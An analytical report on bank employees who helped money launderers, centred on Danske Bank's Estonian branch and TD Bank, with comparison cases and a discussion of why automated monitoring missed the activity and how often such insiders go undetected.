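In 2012 the branch told headquarters that managers could not accept a client without approval from a client committee, headed by the branch's chief anti-money-laundering officer. Murnikov told investigators, in an account that OCCRP published, that agents abroad found prospective clients and sent their details to Kidjajev, who led the unit from 2010, and to a colleague. Kidjajev and the colleague offered the clients to the managers, and the manager who took one on helped prepare the documents needed to pass the bank's checks. The committee then gave final approval. Its members included the branch's chief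 executive, its head of compliance and Kidjajev himself.

A committee of this kind is meant to stop a single dishonest banker from letting in a client. Kidjajev sat on it, so he had a say in decisions about clients his own unit had recruited and whose files it had prepared. The other members could have objected, but they depended on his staff's papers. Bruun & Hjejle also found that the branch's AML staff were not independent of its business side.

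The sources disagree about how closely the branch followed its rules for taking on clients. An outside consultancy concluded in April 2014 that staff "overall followed" these procedures, though it also listed 17 control deficiencies, all critical or significant. That year, the Estonian regulator found no evidence that the branch followed its written procedures. Perhaps the consultants mainly checked whether staff had completed the steps, while the regulator mainly checked whether the steps achieved anything. The head of Estonia's criminal police made a similar point in 2018, telling reporters that the bank had all the internal rules but largely treated them as a formality.

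The branch filed suspicious activity reports on 653 of the 10,000 clients, while the authorities made inquiries about 1,007. In March 2010 Danske's executive board noticed that the branch accounted for 30% of such reports in Estonia, and heard that this was because its standards were higher than other banks'. The explanation that turned out to be closer to the truth was that the branch had far more suspicious clients.

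### Getting past the American banks' monitoring

The automated controls that played a part belonged to other banks. The branch needed accounts at American banks to send dollars, and those banks monitored the payments themselves. At one of them, which the Department of Justice calls U.S. Bank 1, the monitoring system raised large numbers of alerts about the portfolio. When the bank wanted an explanation, it asked the branch, and a relationship manager often supplied the answer.

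In September 2008, branch staff told U.S. Bank 1 that when it questioned a client, they would advise the client to split its business between two or three companies to avoid attention from the American bank's monitoring. When the bank objected, Danske's head of compliance and other executives falsely told it that it had misunderstood.

In December 2011, U.S. Bank 1 asked about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with firms under US sanctions. It also asked whether there was anything more to know about the company or its affiliates. The relationship manager answered no, although the company's owner had three other company accounts at the branch. Two months later, U.S. Bank 1 told her to stop sending the company's payments. She replied that the company no longer had an account, which was true, but the owner kept banking through the other three companies.

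This episode is closer to the claim about automation than anything that happened inside the branch. A monitoring system flagged suspicious payments, analysts asked the manager for an explanation, and she misled them. U.S. Bank 1 processed $34 billion for the portfolio between 2011 and 2013, and its staff later said they would have recommended ending the relationship immediately if they had known the truth. But there is no sign that anyone paid the manager for her answers. The branch depended on dollar payments for its profits, so she had a reason to protect these clients without a bribe. Executives in Copenhagen, who had no client fees to gain, also misled the American banks.

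In August 2013, when Danske was looking for a bank to replace U.S. Bank 1, its head of compliance was willing to vouch for the Estonian branch although he knew it did not screen incoming payments against sanctions lists. He justified this by reasoning that the new American bank's screening software would reject any payments the branch had failed to block.

### What the bankers allegedly sold

According to OCCRP, the bankers ran much of their private business through Beta Consult, a company registered in the Marshall Islands with an account at the branch. Its official owner was a Ukrainian man who told reporters he had never heard of it. Kidjajev received monthly reports of its income at a private email address, and the report for September 2012 showed more than $150,000. Each banker had a code number for invoices, so the team could tell who had made each sale. Other invoices carried the name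 of a graphic designer who had earned €64 for Beta Consult's branding and who denied helping to sell companies through it.

The main product was shell companies. In a 2009 email, Kidjajev told an agent who set up such companies that "our shelf" had sold 13 of them in three months. The most expensive item on the agent's January 2010 price list was a Danish limited partnership, at €4,750. A note on the list described it as a comfortable type of company for opening an account at Danske Bank.

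The investigators' report that OCCRP obtained in 2022 describes a larger operation. Using data from Lidmets's computer, investigators counted more than 1,122 offshore companies that the group created between 2006 and 2010. They also allege that the bankers supplied stand-in directors and fictitious contracts, and sold a "transit service" that moved clients' money through companies the bankers secretly controlled. In a 2014 chat, Murnikov allegedly offered stamped and signed contracts for €1,500 per company.

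Usually, a tenth of each fee went to the company that the bankers used as cover, Kidjajev and Lidmets each took around €50–150, and the banker who made the sale kept the rest. On a €1,500 fee, that banker would have kept between €1,050 and €1,250. A relationship manager took home around €2,000 a month, so two such sales in a month would have more than doubled that income.

The bankers could also help after a payment had attracted attention. Some of the money that a Lithuanian fraudster stole from Facebook in 2015 reached accounts at the branch. One of the suspected bankers approved the transfers and assured compliance officers that the payments were legitimate. At TD Bank, Ayala offered similar help, saying he would contact whoever was handling a blocked account.

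Investigators believe that Kidjajev and Lidmets started selling these services in 2005, when they worked for Sampo. If that is right, the business began two years before Danske bought the branch, and it can't have been a response to automation there.

### The loans and the Goldcraft account

Goldcraft Universal was a British partnership that supposedly belonged to an elderly Serbian man, who told OCCRP that he had never heard of the company and thought someone might have stolen his identity. Lidmets, who then headed the unit, personally approved the papers for its account in 2008. Between March 2011 and September 2012, about $2 million stolen from a Georgian government investment fund passed through the account.

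Over the same period Goldcraft paid $500,000 in four instalments to Eridan, a company in Tallinn. The bank records describe the money as a loan, but reporters found no sign of any repayment in Eridan's accounts. Estonian police suspected that these were covert payments to Lidmets for opening the Goldcraft account and concealing its real owner. Lidmets told OCCRP that he could not comment because of the criminal investigation.

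The $500,000 payment is the closest thing to a bribe in the public record on the branch, but its timing complicates that reading. Danske fired Lidmets in April 2010, almost a year before the stolen money started to arrive, so he no longer controlled anything at the bank that Goldcraft could pay him to use. The payment could have been a late reward for opening the account, but that favour would have been up to four years old.

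Another possibility is that Lidmets had a share in the business. The bank fired him after an internal audit found that someone had used his IP address to log in to accounts connected to the same Serbian man. The $500,000 also equaled a quarter of the stolen money, whereas the known bribes at TD Bank came to less than 0.2% of the money moved. A payment of that size looks more like a partner's cut than a fee for opening an account, though other money may have passed through the Goldcraft account.

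An anonymous Panamanian company owned Eridan from 2008, and Lidmets became a joint owner only in 2013. By 2009 Eridan had also borrowed more than €1.7 million from Korberg, another of the branch's clients that supposedly belonged to the Serbian man, and Korberg later cancelled much of the debt. Eridan used the money to buy and renovate two houses in Tallinn, and rented one of them cheaply to a gym that belonged to Lidmets's wife. So Lidmets's family seems to have benefited from the loans, at least through low rent, before he owned any of Eridan.

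Agnevštšikov's loan is harder to interpret. In 2015, shortly after leaving the bank, he paid €23,850 and then €120,000 in cash into his accounts. He said a Ukrainian man had lent him the money for a flat and a new company. A man of the same name owned three companies whose accounts Agnevštšikov had managed at Danske. Borrowing from a former client is not in itself a crime, and the public record does not show what, if anything, the lender got in return.

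### Bribes, side businesses and sales

State prosecutor Marek Vahing said that the bribery suspicion announced when police arrested Danske's bankers in 2018 had nothing to do with the laundering at the bank. "We didn't lodge the bribery suspicion against them for Danske," ERR News quoted him as saying. The prosecutor general had said that one suspect was also suspected of accepting a bribe and another of helping, so readers of the Estonian coverage could easily conclude that prosecutors had accused the bankers of taking bribes from launderers.

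Vahing had caused some of the confusion himself by mentioning that investigators received tips in 2017 that the activity at Danske was "conducted for bribes". But the published summaries of the 2023 indictment describe money laundering and no bribery charge. OCCRP reported in 2020 that investigators were examining whether Kidjajev had taken a bribe at Citadele, the bank where he worked after Danske. That may be the separate matter Vahing had in mind.

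A bribe pays an employee to break a duty to the employer. An employee with a side business sells their own service, which may or may not conflict with the job. Commission rewards employees for bringing in customers, and it can make them careless about who those customers are even if no one is corrupt. All three can lead to the same client getting an account, but they call for different remedies.

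| Payment | Who received it | How firm the evidence is | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for shell companies and documents | The bankers, allegedly through Beta Consult | Danske admitted that staff created companies for a fee; the rest comes from leaked files | Side business |
| A percentage of the money passing through accounts | The bankers | Investigators' allegation | Bribe or side business |
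| Goldcraft's $500,000 | Eridan | Police suspicion | Bribe or partner's share |
| Commission for finding clients | 25 outside agents | Bruun & Hjejle's finding | Sales |
| Profits from the portfolio | The branch | Danske's admission and Bruun & Hjejle's figures | Sales |

In practice, a side business like this one is close to bribery. Anyone can buy a Marshall Islands company from a specialist agent, but clients had a reason to buy from a relationship manager at Danske, who could also get the company an account and would not ask awkward questions about its owner. Clients were presumably paying partly for that. Anyone using the case as evidence about bribery should still distinguish the side business from bribery, though prosecutors would not need to.

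The amounts also suggest that the Estonian case differed from the bribery at TD Bank. Prosecutors seized nearly €10 million of property that they say the defendants earned from laundering services, or roughly 0.7% of the money in the charges. That is several times the share that TD Bank's insiders are known to have received, as one might expect if the Estonian bankers designed and ran the schemes instead of just taking bribes.

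Commercial pressure may explain as much as any of these private payments. The Estonian regulator concluded that the branch put profit ahead of legally required checks. Even bankers with no side income would have had an incentive to keep these clients.

### Howard Wilkinson's warnings

On December 27, 2013, Howard Wilkinson, a senior employee at the branch, emailed an executive board member and several colleagues under the heading "Whistleblowing disclosure – knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". (Danske's plea papers and Bruun & Hjejle call him only the whistleblower.) He described a British partnership that had filed false accounts with the UK's company register. He wrote that when he raised this within the branch, an employee helped the partnership "fix" the error by filing new accounts that were also false. The bank continued to deal with the partnership.

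Wilkinson reported three more customers in January 2014 and added further allegations in March and April. Internal auditors from headquarters confirmed within a few days that some clients were shell companies with false or inadequate papers. One auditor noted that relationship managers seemed to know more about their clients than they had put in the files. A branch employee told the auditors that the files left out the real owners because naming them could cause problems for the clients if the Russian authorities asked for information.

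Earlier audits, which branch employees had carried out almost entirely by themselves, were much more favorable. In November 2012, an audit gave the branch's anti-money-laundering work the best of four possible ratings and made no recommendations.

Wilkinson had warned about collusion by staff as well as about clients, and the bank did least about the collusion. In May 2014 its legal department hired an outside firm to investigate the alleged wrongdoing, but Danske cancelled the contract after two senior executives objected, partly out of concern that the investigation would cause more "drama". Later that month the legal department sent the compliance department a "full list" of his allegations that left out internal collusion. By October the executive board had heard that the bank had investigated everything he had reported, but the bank did not investigate the branch's employees until newspapers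 exposed the case in 2017.

Danske wound down the client portfolio gradually, partly because executives hoped to sell it, and closed it only in January 2016. About $40 billion more went through American banks between 2014 and 2016.

Prosecutors say the bankers hid their business from the rest of the branch. The branch also hid things from headquarters. The bank has admitted that in 2013 branch executives discussed how to "camouflage" the portfolio from Copenhagen. Even so, Wilkinson learned enough as an employee in Tallinn to raise the alarm without needing access to the bankers' private emails.

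### The trial

Harju County Court in Tallinn opened the trial of the six former employees on November 13, 2023. The charges cover money from eight underlying crimes in Russia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Switzerland, the United States and Iran. Prosecutors have to prove those crimes as well as the laundering. Vahing said in 2018 that failure to prove the underlying crimes had held back earlier Estonian cases.

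There are six defendants, fewer than investigators once expected. Their report concerned 19 bankers. Two turned out not to have been involved, two gave evidence, and OCCRP expected charges against the other 15. ERR News' *Photos*, an article on the trial's opening, lists Lidmets as a relationship manager, but OCCRP says he ran the unit until Danske fired him. The charges against all six cover 2007 to 2015. If prosecutors mean that Lidmets took part throughout, they are accusing him of laundering money through the branch for five years after he stopped working there.

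Other parts of the case have ended. A Lithuanian woman admitted laundering money through limited partnerships with accounts at the branch, and a Danish court brought her total sentence to eight years, according to The Nomad Today (2025). Danske's former chief executive, Thomas Borgen, will not face trial (Money Laundering Bulletin, *No Danske executives to be prosecuted*). The bank completed its US probation in December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Danske Bank Says DoJ Probation Over Estonia Scandal Has Ended*, 2025). No report of a verdict on the six bankers had turned up by early December 2026, more than three years after their trial opened.

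## Other bank employees paid to help launderers, and how many there are

Courts in Denmark and the United States sentenced several more bank employees in 2026 for helping criminals, and similar cases go back to the 1990s. Most of these employees opened accounts or looked after clients, and none reviewed alerts. Launderers may have little use for alert analysts, or bribed analysts may be very hard to catch. No published count of insiders is good enough to distinguish between these explanations.

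### A savings-bank adviser in Denmark

On September 1, 2026, a court in Hillerød, north of Copenhagen, sentenced a former adviser at the savings bank Sparekassen Sjælland-Fyn to four years in prison for serious money laundering. The court gave the same sentence to his older brother, a former member of the Bandidos motorcycle gang, and sentenced three other men to prison. Both brothers are appealing.

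The court's summary, which B.T.'s *Bankrådgiver og storebror dømmes for grov hvidvask* (2026) reports, describes a simple method. Large sums arrived in the accounts of three companies, labelled as payments for invoices, and left almost at once, mostly for accounts abroad. This went on from late 2019 to March 2021. The court found the five men guilty of laundering between 11.3 million and 80 million kroner, a small part of which they had only attempted to launder. (80 million kroner is roughly $12 million.)

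Hansen (2026) reports in *Storebror er rocker. Lillebror var hans insider i banken* that the adviser opened accounts for his brother's network, advised its members and did not alert the bank. He received a total of 12,500 kroner (roughly $2,000), or about 0.016% of the 80 million kroner. That is close to the share that Wilfredo Aquino took in gift cards at TD Bank.

Money doesn't seem to have been the adviser's main reason for helping. His older brother told Hansen that he had threatened the adviser, and the adviser told the court that his brother had phoned him almost hourly. The adviser did ask for a larger cut in February 2021, when he sent his brother an encrypted message demanding compensation because he could lose his job. He also refused to ever open another account for anyone, according to the message quoted in *Bankmand og eksrocker dømt for hvidvask* (Hagemann-Nielsen, 2026).

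A bank looking for corrupt staff by checking for unexplained income would have found little in this case. Launderers don't need to bribe an employee if they can frighten or are related to one.

The adviser helped mainly by opening accounts and keeping quiet, which only a person could do. Monitoring software can detect invoice money that leaves as soon as it arrives, but the reports of the trial don't mention whether the bank's software raised any alerts. The adviser's lawyer argued that his manager, his manager's manager or the compliance department should have noticed. The bank, now called SJF Bank, declined to comment. According to messages between the men, the network had another insider at a different savings bank, whom the older brother rated as good but not quite as good as the adviser.

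### A relationship manager in Brooklyn

Renat Abramov, a relationship manager at a bank branch in Sheepshead Bay, Brooklyn, used fake registration documents to open accounts for people who posed as the owners of medical equipment companies. His accomplices deposited cheques they had fraudulently obtained from private insurers and from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. More than $8 million went through the bank and then into offshore accounts and cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brooklyn Banker Pleads Guilty to Laundering Proceeds of Medicare Fraud*.

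The fraud took place before the money reached Abramov, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder it. HHS-OIG's *Former Brooklyn Bank Manager Sentenced to Prison for Laundering Proceeds* (2026) reports that a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2026. Prosecutors call him a member of the criminal organisation but do not mention any payment to him, so his case should not be counted as a proven bribe.

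Medicare cheques paid to a medical equipment company look like ordinary income, and the U.S. Department of Justice notes that they appeared legitimate because of who had issued them. A system that compares a customer's payments with its stated business would have been unlikely to flag them. The company had given false information about its business and its owner, and Abramov was one of the people whose job was to check that information.

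Abramov's bank is not known to have discovered what he was doing. *Unsealed Records Name Banker in Massive US Health Care Fraud* reports that the FBI and the health department's inspector general began investigating the wider fraud in spring 2023, and puts the network's takings at $941 million. The $8 million in Abramov's case is less than 1% of that, so the network must have had many other ways of moving its money. Arnold & Porter's *Follow the Money* (2026) quotes prosecutors as saying that their health care fraud unit had never before convicted a former bank employee of laundering such proceeds.

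### Two fraud cases at TD Bank

Edward Low and Cheungkin Lam also took bribes as bank employees, but mostly for helping with fraud rather than laundering. Both worked for TD Bank in New York in early 2021 and passed customers' confidential details to thieves, who used the details to take over accounts.

Lam was a financial service representative at a branch in Fresh Meadows, Queens. He looked for customers with a lot of money by making unauthorised searches and emailing his supervisors for monthly "large balance reports". The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Cheungkin Lam* (2026) puts his bribes for this information at about $146,000. In March 2021 the thieves took at least $417,300 from one customer, mainly over two days, and TD Bank reimbursed the customer. In all, the thieves tried to steal about $6.5 million and got about $3.4 million.

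Low received at least $26,700 for similar help, which led to $484,572 of fraud at TD Bank. He also processed some of the thieves' transactions, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. In July 2026, a court sentenced him to 24 months.

In May 2022, Lam bribed Low, who was then working at another bank, to open an account for Late Night Bistro Inc, a company with no legitimate business, in the name of someone who was not present. Fraudsters then used the account to receive and launder money, including at least $47,195 from one victim, and Lam kept a fee of about $9,000. The scheme closely resembles the account opening at TD Bank's New Jersey and Florida branches, but prosecutors charged it as making false bank entries, and the sums were small compared with the thefts.

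Lam pleaded guilty in May 2026 and faced sentencing on October 15. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Fraud Schemes at Two Financial Institutions* reports at least $155,000 in total bribes, which seems to be the $146,000 plus the $9,000 fee. American Banker's *TD insider pleads guilty in $3.4M account fraud* counts him as the fifth former TD worker to admit a job-related crime in a New Jersey federal court in 2026. It reports that the earlier four moved drug money, but that doesn't fit Low, who pleaded guilty in February.

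Fraud paid these insiders a far larger share of the money than laundering paid the others. Lam's bribes came to about 4.3% of what the thieves stole with his help and Low's to about 5.5%, whereas the known bribes to TD Bank's laundering insiders were all below 0.2% of the money moved. One likely reason is that a thief keeps the stolen money, while a launderer must return most of the money to a client and can pay bribes only out of a commission. Theft also produces a victim who complains, so the insider runs a greater risk. Statistics that combine the two crimes will give a misleading idea of what it costs to bribe a bank employee.

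### Older cases

Bankers were selling this kind of help well before banks had today's monitoring systems. In February 2000 Lucy Edwards, a vice-president at the Bank of New York who dealt with Eastern European clients from London, pleaded guilty with her husband, Peter Berlin. About $7 billion had passed through accounts belonging to Berlin's companies between 1996 and 1999, much of it from Russians avoiding taxes and customs duties. The couple admitted receiving about $1.8 million in commissions, or 0.026% of the total.

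Berlin's companies had the bank's own payment software in an office in Queens, which was unusual for the time and let Russian bankers send wires without going through a clerk for each one. Automation made Edwards's help more valuable because she helped get clients into a system that then moved their money with few human checks. She was not the last human check on an automated system, so her case does not fit the claim's explanation of why automation makes insiders more valuable.

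In the Deutsche Bank case of 2011 to 2015, a client in Moscow bought Russian shares for roubles through the bank, and at about the same time a related company sold the same number of the same shares through London for dollars. The trades cancelled out, but they turned roubles into dollars outside Russia. In its consent order of January 2017, the New York State Department of Financial Services put the total at more than $10 billion and fined the bank $425 million.

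The department thought that a supervisor on the Moscow desk may have taken a bribe. It pointed to payments of about $3.8 million to a close relative, many of them described as financial consulting. The payments equaled less than 0.04% of the money moved. The order settled a case against the bank, so the bribery allegation did not have to be proved in court. When a European bank asked about one of the companies behind the trades in 2014, the supervisor sent a reassuring reply, much as a Danske relationship manager had done when an American bank questioned her clients. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined Deutsche Bank separately, found that the bank had no automated system for detecting suspicious trades, so any bribe to the supervisor was not for getting past one.

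In November 2016 the Indian government cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes overnight, leaving people a few weeks to take them to a bank. Because the other ways of using the notes had closed, bank staff who could still accept them became worth bribing for anyone with a hoard of undeclared cash. In December the Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, arrested two managers from an Axis Bank branch in Delhi and alleged that they had accepted gold bars for helping to convert old notes. The claim about automation rests on the same reasoning, but in India a government order closed the other routes, and the arrests don't prove that the managers took bribes.

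The table sets the seven cases side by side.

| Employee | Crime | Payment | What the employee provided | How automated the control was | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, Danish savings bank | Laundering | 12,500 kroner | Accounts, advice, silence | Manual | Not public |
| Renat Abramov, relationship manager, Brooklyn | Laundering | None stated | Accounts for false owners | Manual entry that software relied on | Federal investigators |
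| Cheungkin Lam, branch representative, TD Bank | **Fraud** | About $146,000 | Customer data | Computer access that a person could misuse | Federal investigators brought the case; first tip not public |
| Edward Low, branch employee, TD Bank and another bank | **Fraud** | At least $26,700 | Customer data; an account for a shell company | Computer access; manual account opening | Federal investigators brought the case; first tip not public |
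| Lucy Edwards, vice-president, Bank of New York | Laundering | About $1.8 million, with her husband | Accounts and payment software | Electronic payments with weak human oversight | Outside investigators |
| Supervisor, Deutsche Bank Moscow | Suspected laundering | About $3.8 million to a relative; suspected bribe | Trades; reassurance to another bank | No automated detection of suspicious trades | A European bank asked questions in 2014 |
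| Two managers, Axis Bank Delhi | Alleged laundering | Gold bars, allegedly | Conversion of cancelled notes | Manual | Indian authorities |

### Why account openers outnumber analysts

As in the TD Bank cases, none of the bribed employees were alert analysts, probably in part because launderers have less access to them. The Danish adviser's brother had known him all his life, and a customer who visits a branch every week soon learns which employees are friendly. But an alert goes to an analyst in another building whose name the customer never learns. To bribe that analyst, a launderer would have to find out who had the case, and the next alert might go to someone else.

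Bribing an employee to open accounts also helps a launderer earlier and for longer than paying an analyst to clear alerts. One bribed employee can supply dozens of accounts, and the launderer can abandon any that the bank starts to question. Paying an analyst to clear an alert saves only one account, perhaps only until the next alert.

These reasons would matter less at a bank with a small review team, or where the same analyst always handles the same customers. They would also matter less if an analyst approached the launderers. Analysts can see which customers look guilty, so a dishonest analyst would know whom to ask for money.

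The TD Bank case offers modest evidence that bribed analysts are uncommon. Banks' case-management systems normally record who closed each alert, so investigators who have identified a laundering network can check whether one analyst kept clearing its accounts. They had good reason to check in a case that large, and the public charges don't include an analyst. But a bribed analyst could still have gone uncharged, because prosecutors would have to show that someone paid for the bad decisions, and an overworked analyst could have made the same ones.

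### What the published counts measure

Suspicious activity reports should be the best American source. US rules require banks to report suspected insider abuse of any amount, without the usual $5,000 minimum. The form has boxes for "bribery or gratuity" and "misuse of position or self-dealing", and FinCEN publishes totals by category.

Those totals count reports, not bribed employees. A bank can tick several boxes on one report and file several reports on one person. The bribery box also covers customers suspected of paying off a public official, and misuse of position includes employees who benefit themselves, for example by approving their own loans. Most importantly, a bank can report only what it suspects. TD Bank did not identify any of its five account-opening insiders until October 2023, so its earlier reports are very unlikely to have named them as suspects.

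The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, publishes its *Report to the Nations* every two years. For the report, it asks its members to describe the largest case of workplace fraud they have recently investigated. The 2024 edition covered 1,921 cases from 138 countries, with a median loss of $145,000. Tips exposed 43% of the cases. Nearly half of all the cases involved some form of corruption, a category that includes bribes, conflicts of interest and kickbacks from suppliers.

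The survey is useful evidence of how employers catch dishonest staff, but weak evidence about bank employees who help launderers. It covers only each examiner's largest case, measured by the employer's loss, so it leaves out most small ones. A bank loses nothing when a teller opens an account for a launderer, and may earn fees on the account until a regulator intervenes. An examiner who had investigated both Lam and Leonardo Ayala, the TD Bank employee in Florida who took over $6,000 from launderers, would probably have reported Lam's case to the association.

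In Britain the fraud-prevention service Cifas keeps a database of people whom its member organisations have caught behaving dishonestly at work or when applying for a job. Members should have enough evidence to support a report to the police before they add a name, so each entry is fairly reliable, but employees whom a bank suspects without such evidence should not appear. The database gains only a few hundred people a year, from banks and many other kinds of employer. They include thieves, people who misused personal data and applicants who lied about their qualifications.

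None of these sources gives the share of employees in a given job who take launderers' money in a given year. To calculate it, one would need to know how many people hold the job and how many of them are corrupt, and even the total number of AML staff is known only vaguely.

### The cases nobody finds

Asking the banks directly has not worked well. In October 2026 the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten published a survey of the country's banks, and only one said its own staff had come under suspicion as insiders. Experts consulted for *Kriminelle insidere i banker er et »udbredt« problem* (Hansen, 2026) found this hard to believe. A leading Swedish expert said in *Danske banker ser ikke kriminelle insidere hos dem* (Hansen, 2026) that the Danish banks were underestimating the threat.

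The banks may sincerely not know of anyone if they have never looked hard. But Mona-Lisa Schnell, a consultant on insiders and financial crime, told Hansen that banks dismiss possible insiders discreetly when they find them. Flemming Klausen, a former investigator, said that employees threatened by criminals have nowhere safe to seek help, because banks' whistleblower schemes are internal and the employee may already have done something wrong. Both problems keep cases out of the courts. Denmark's tax authority estimates that criminals launder 68 billion kroner a year in the country, yet Hansen calls the savings-bank trial one of the first of its kind.

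Swedish police searched messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, for signs of bank insiders and found them "everywhere", in Hansen's words. The Danish police apparently did not search for them. The difference between the two countries' numbers may therefore be due more to whether police looked than to how honest the bankers are. Criminals' messages are biased evidence too, since they cover only people who used that service, and a criminal may boast of a bank contact who does not exist. But they can reveal insiders the bank hasn't noticed.

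With two separate lists of this kind, one could in principle estimate the total number of insiders, including those on neither list. Suppose that banks had identified 40 insiders and police messages had revealed 30, with six people on both lists. The banks would then have caught a fifth of the insiders known to police. If they had caught the same share of all insiders, their 40 would be a fifth of the total, which would be about 200. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method fails if some people are hard to find by either route, as a careful analyst who dealt with one launderer in person would be.

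A corrupt analyst's work is also unusually easy to hide. An analyst who spends 30 to 45 minutes on each alert and works eight hours a day, 220 days a year, handles about 2,300 to 3,500 alerts a year. If 90% of them are false, an honest analyst clears at least 2,100. Clearing five more for a launderer would raise that number by less than 0.25%, which no manager would notice in the totals. Someone would have to reopen those five cases, and even then each decision might pass for a reasonable judgement or an ordinary mistake.

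Opening a false account leaves much more evidence than a bribed analyst does, as the case against Nunez-Flores showed. If launderers bribed 100 account openers and 100 analysts, and investigators caught 20 of the openers but only one of the analysts, court cases would make bribed openers look 20 times as common as bribed analysts, although the numbers were equal.

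## Laundering that passed automated controls without a bribe

Launderers often get money through a bank without bribing anyone. If money passes as easily without a bribe, then bribes were probably not the decisive failure in the cases that involved them. TD Bank is the best case for this comparison because one large network laundered money there without any known bribe while other launderers were bribing branch staff.

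### The jewelry network at TD Bank

From March 2021 to March 2023, a group posing as wholesale dealers in diamonds, gold and jewelry moved about $123 million through TD Bank, using the accounts of at least five shell companies. The group deposited more than $122 million in cash in a single account and quickly transferred most of it to its other accounts at the bank. The U.S. Department of Justice did not mention any bribe in connection with this network in its charges against TD Bank. Prosecutors were looking into corrupt staff at the bank, so the omission is some evidence that no bribe was paid, but a small one, such as a gift card, could have gone unnoticed.

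The bank knew from the start that the companies were connected, because their accounts had the same signatories. It rated the accounts as high-risk because the companies supposedly traded in precious metals. Branch staff sent the AML unit two referrals and warned that the cash deposits were "excessive for their type of industry". But the bank's software raised no alerts on the main deposit account, and the bank filed no suspicious activity report on the network until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022. By then the accounts had been open for over 13 months and nearly $120 million had gone through them. Only about $3 million followed in the next 11 months, which suggests that the network was easy to stop once somebody looked at it.

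Before April 2022 the jewelry network was moving about $9 million a month. Da Ying Sze, known as David, gave gift cards to branch staff and moved $474 million in 38 months, or about $12.5 million a month. The network with no known bribes therefore moved about three-quarters as much per month as David, and the difference may just reflect how much cash each had to deposit.

### What the software missed

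TD Bank had scenarios for large cash activity by business customers but switched several of them off in about 2011. It planned to test them, adjust the thresholds and switch them back on, but it didn't, and they stayed off until late 2022. Prosecutors calculated that one of them would have raised about 161 alerts on the jewelry network's deposit account in 13 months, or about three a week. It would have raised another 271 on David's business accounts.

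The jewelry network then moved the money between its own accounts, which went unnoticed for a different reason. The bank's scenarios for detecting money that leaves an account soon after it arrives ignored transfers from one TD Bank account to another. An employee pointed out this gap in mid-2019. The bank added a new scenario to its development list in early 2020 but never built it.

The bank left several kinds of payment out of its monitoring, including internal transfers, most checks, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries much of America's payroll and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

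These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was worth about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000, so the bank was covering its larger payments more thoroughly. Prosecutors also acknowledge that some of the unmonitored activity was low-risk. But from 2008 on, the bank never systematically reviewed its decisions about which payments to leave out, so those decisions weren't based on a recent judgment that the payments were safe. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic clearing-house payments to medium, largely because it wasn't monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a proposal to start.

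The missing alerts might not have stopped anyone. In 2013 TD Bank paid $37.5 million in penalties for failing to file timely reports on about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. Its software had raised numerous alerts about that activity. David's accounts also set off some alerts, but his deposits continued. The 161 missing alerts would have gone to an understaffed unit with a backlog, although three alerts a week about the same account would have been harder to overlook than two referrals in two years.

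#### A rule that could hardly ever raise an alert

The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017 but did not monitor it until March 2020. In August 2020 it added Zelle payments to its two wire-transfer scenarios for personal accounts, which had five-day thresholds of $10,000 for money coming in and $9,000 for money going out. However, personal customers were limited to $10,000 of Zelle activity in any 30 days.

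A customer could therefore never receive enough through Zelle alone to trigger the incoming rule. The outgoing rule could be triggered only if a customer used more than 90% of the monthly allowance within five days.

| How a customer sends money by Zelle over 30 days | Largest five-day total | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| $333 every day | $1,665 | No |
| $2,500 once a week, four times | $2,500 | No |
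| $9,000 in one day and $1,000 a week later | $9,000 | No |
| $9,500 within five days | $9,500 | Yes |

Someone sending the maximum in equal daily amounts would have stayed below a fifth of the threshold. A launderer with 20 personal accounts could have sent $200,000 a month this way without triggering either scenario. The bribes that TD Bank's insiders received through Zelle were also far too small to trigger either scenario.

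The bank's customers sent over $75 billion through Zelle during the period covered by the charges. In July 2021, AML executives told the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that they were conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was true, but it would have misled anyone who did not compare the thresholds with the 30-day limit. Several employees asked for a scenario suited to Zelle, but the AML group put that project on hold in late 2021.

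### The branches raised the alarm

Branch staff are supposed to notice what software can't, and many at TD Bank did. One wrote in a January 2020 referral that David's deposits might be laundering. Another reported that November that staff were "not comfortable" with deposits they knew to be highly suspicious. Late that year, a branch manager appealed to several regional managers because the tellers no longer wanted to handle the transactions. In February 2021, a branch employee saw that David's network had bought more than $1 million of official bank checks with cash in one day and asked how that was not money laundering, to which a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

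Staff did not report everything. For example, nobody referred the $372,000 transaction that a camera recorded in July 2020. But the AML unit still had more warnings than it was willing to handle. The team that received referrals was short of staff and often fell behind, so it tried to reduce the number coming in. In August 2020 a senior manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals on a customer unless the unusual activity changed or went on for more than 60 days.

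This procedure contradicted the bank's own policy. It especially suited customers like David, who did much the same thing every day, so there was rarely a change to report. At his average pace, about $25 million would have gone through the bank in 60 days. Some employees took the instruction to mean that the bank knew about his deposits and found the risk acceptable.

David gave out gift cards to keep his transactions moving, but during his last six months at TD Bank, the anti-money-laundering unit also helped him without being bribed, by telling honest employees to stop reporting him.

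The AML unit also had good information that did not depend on the branches. Throughout 2020, the executive responsible for Bank Secrecy Act compliance received regular reports on large cash transactions and official bank checks. The February report showed that two of David's companies had bought $8.5 million of these checks, $8.3 million of that with cash, and were the largest buyers at two branches. Later reports highlighted other accounts in his network. The executive said she hadn't read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were also getting them, but she was the only recipient.

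### A flat budget and late closures

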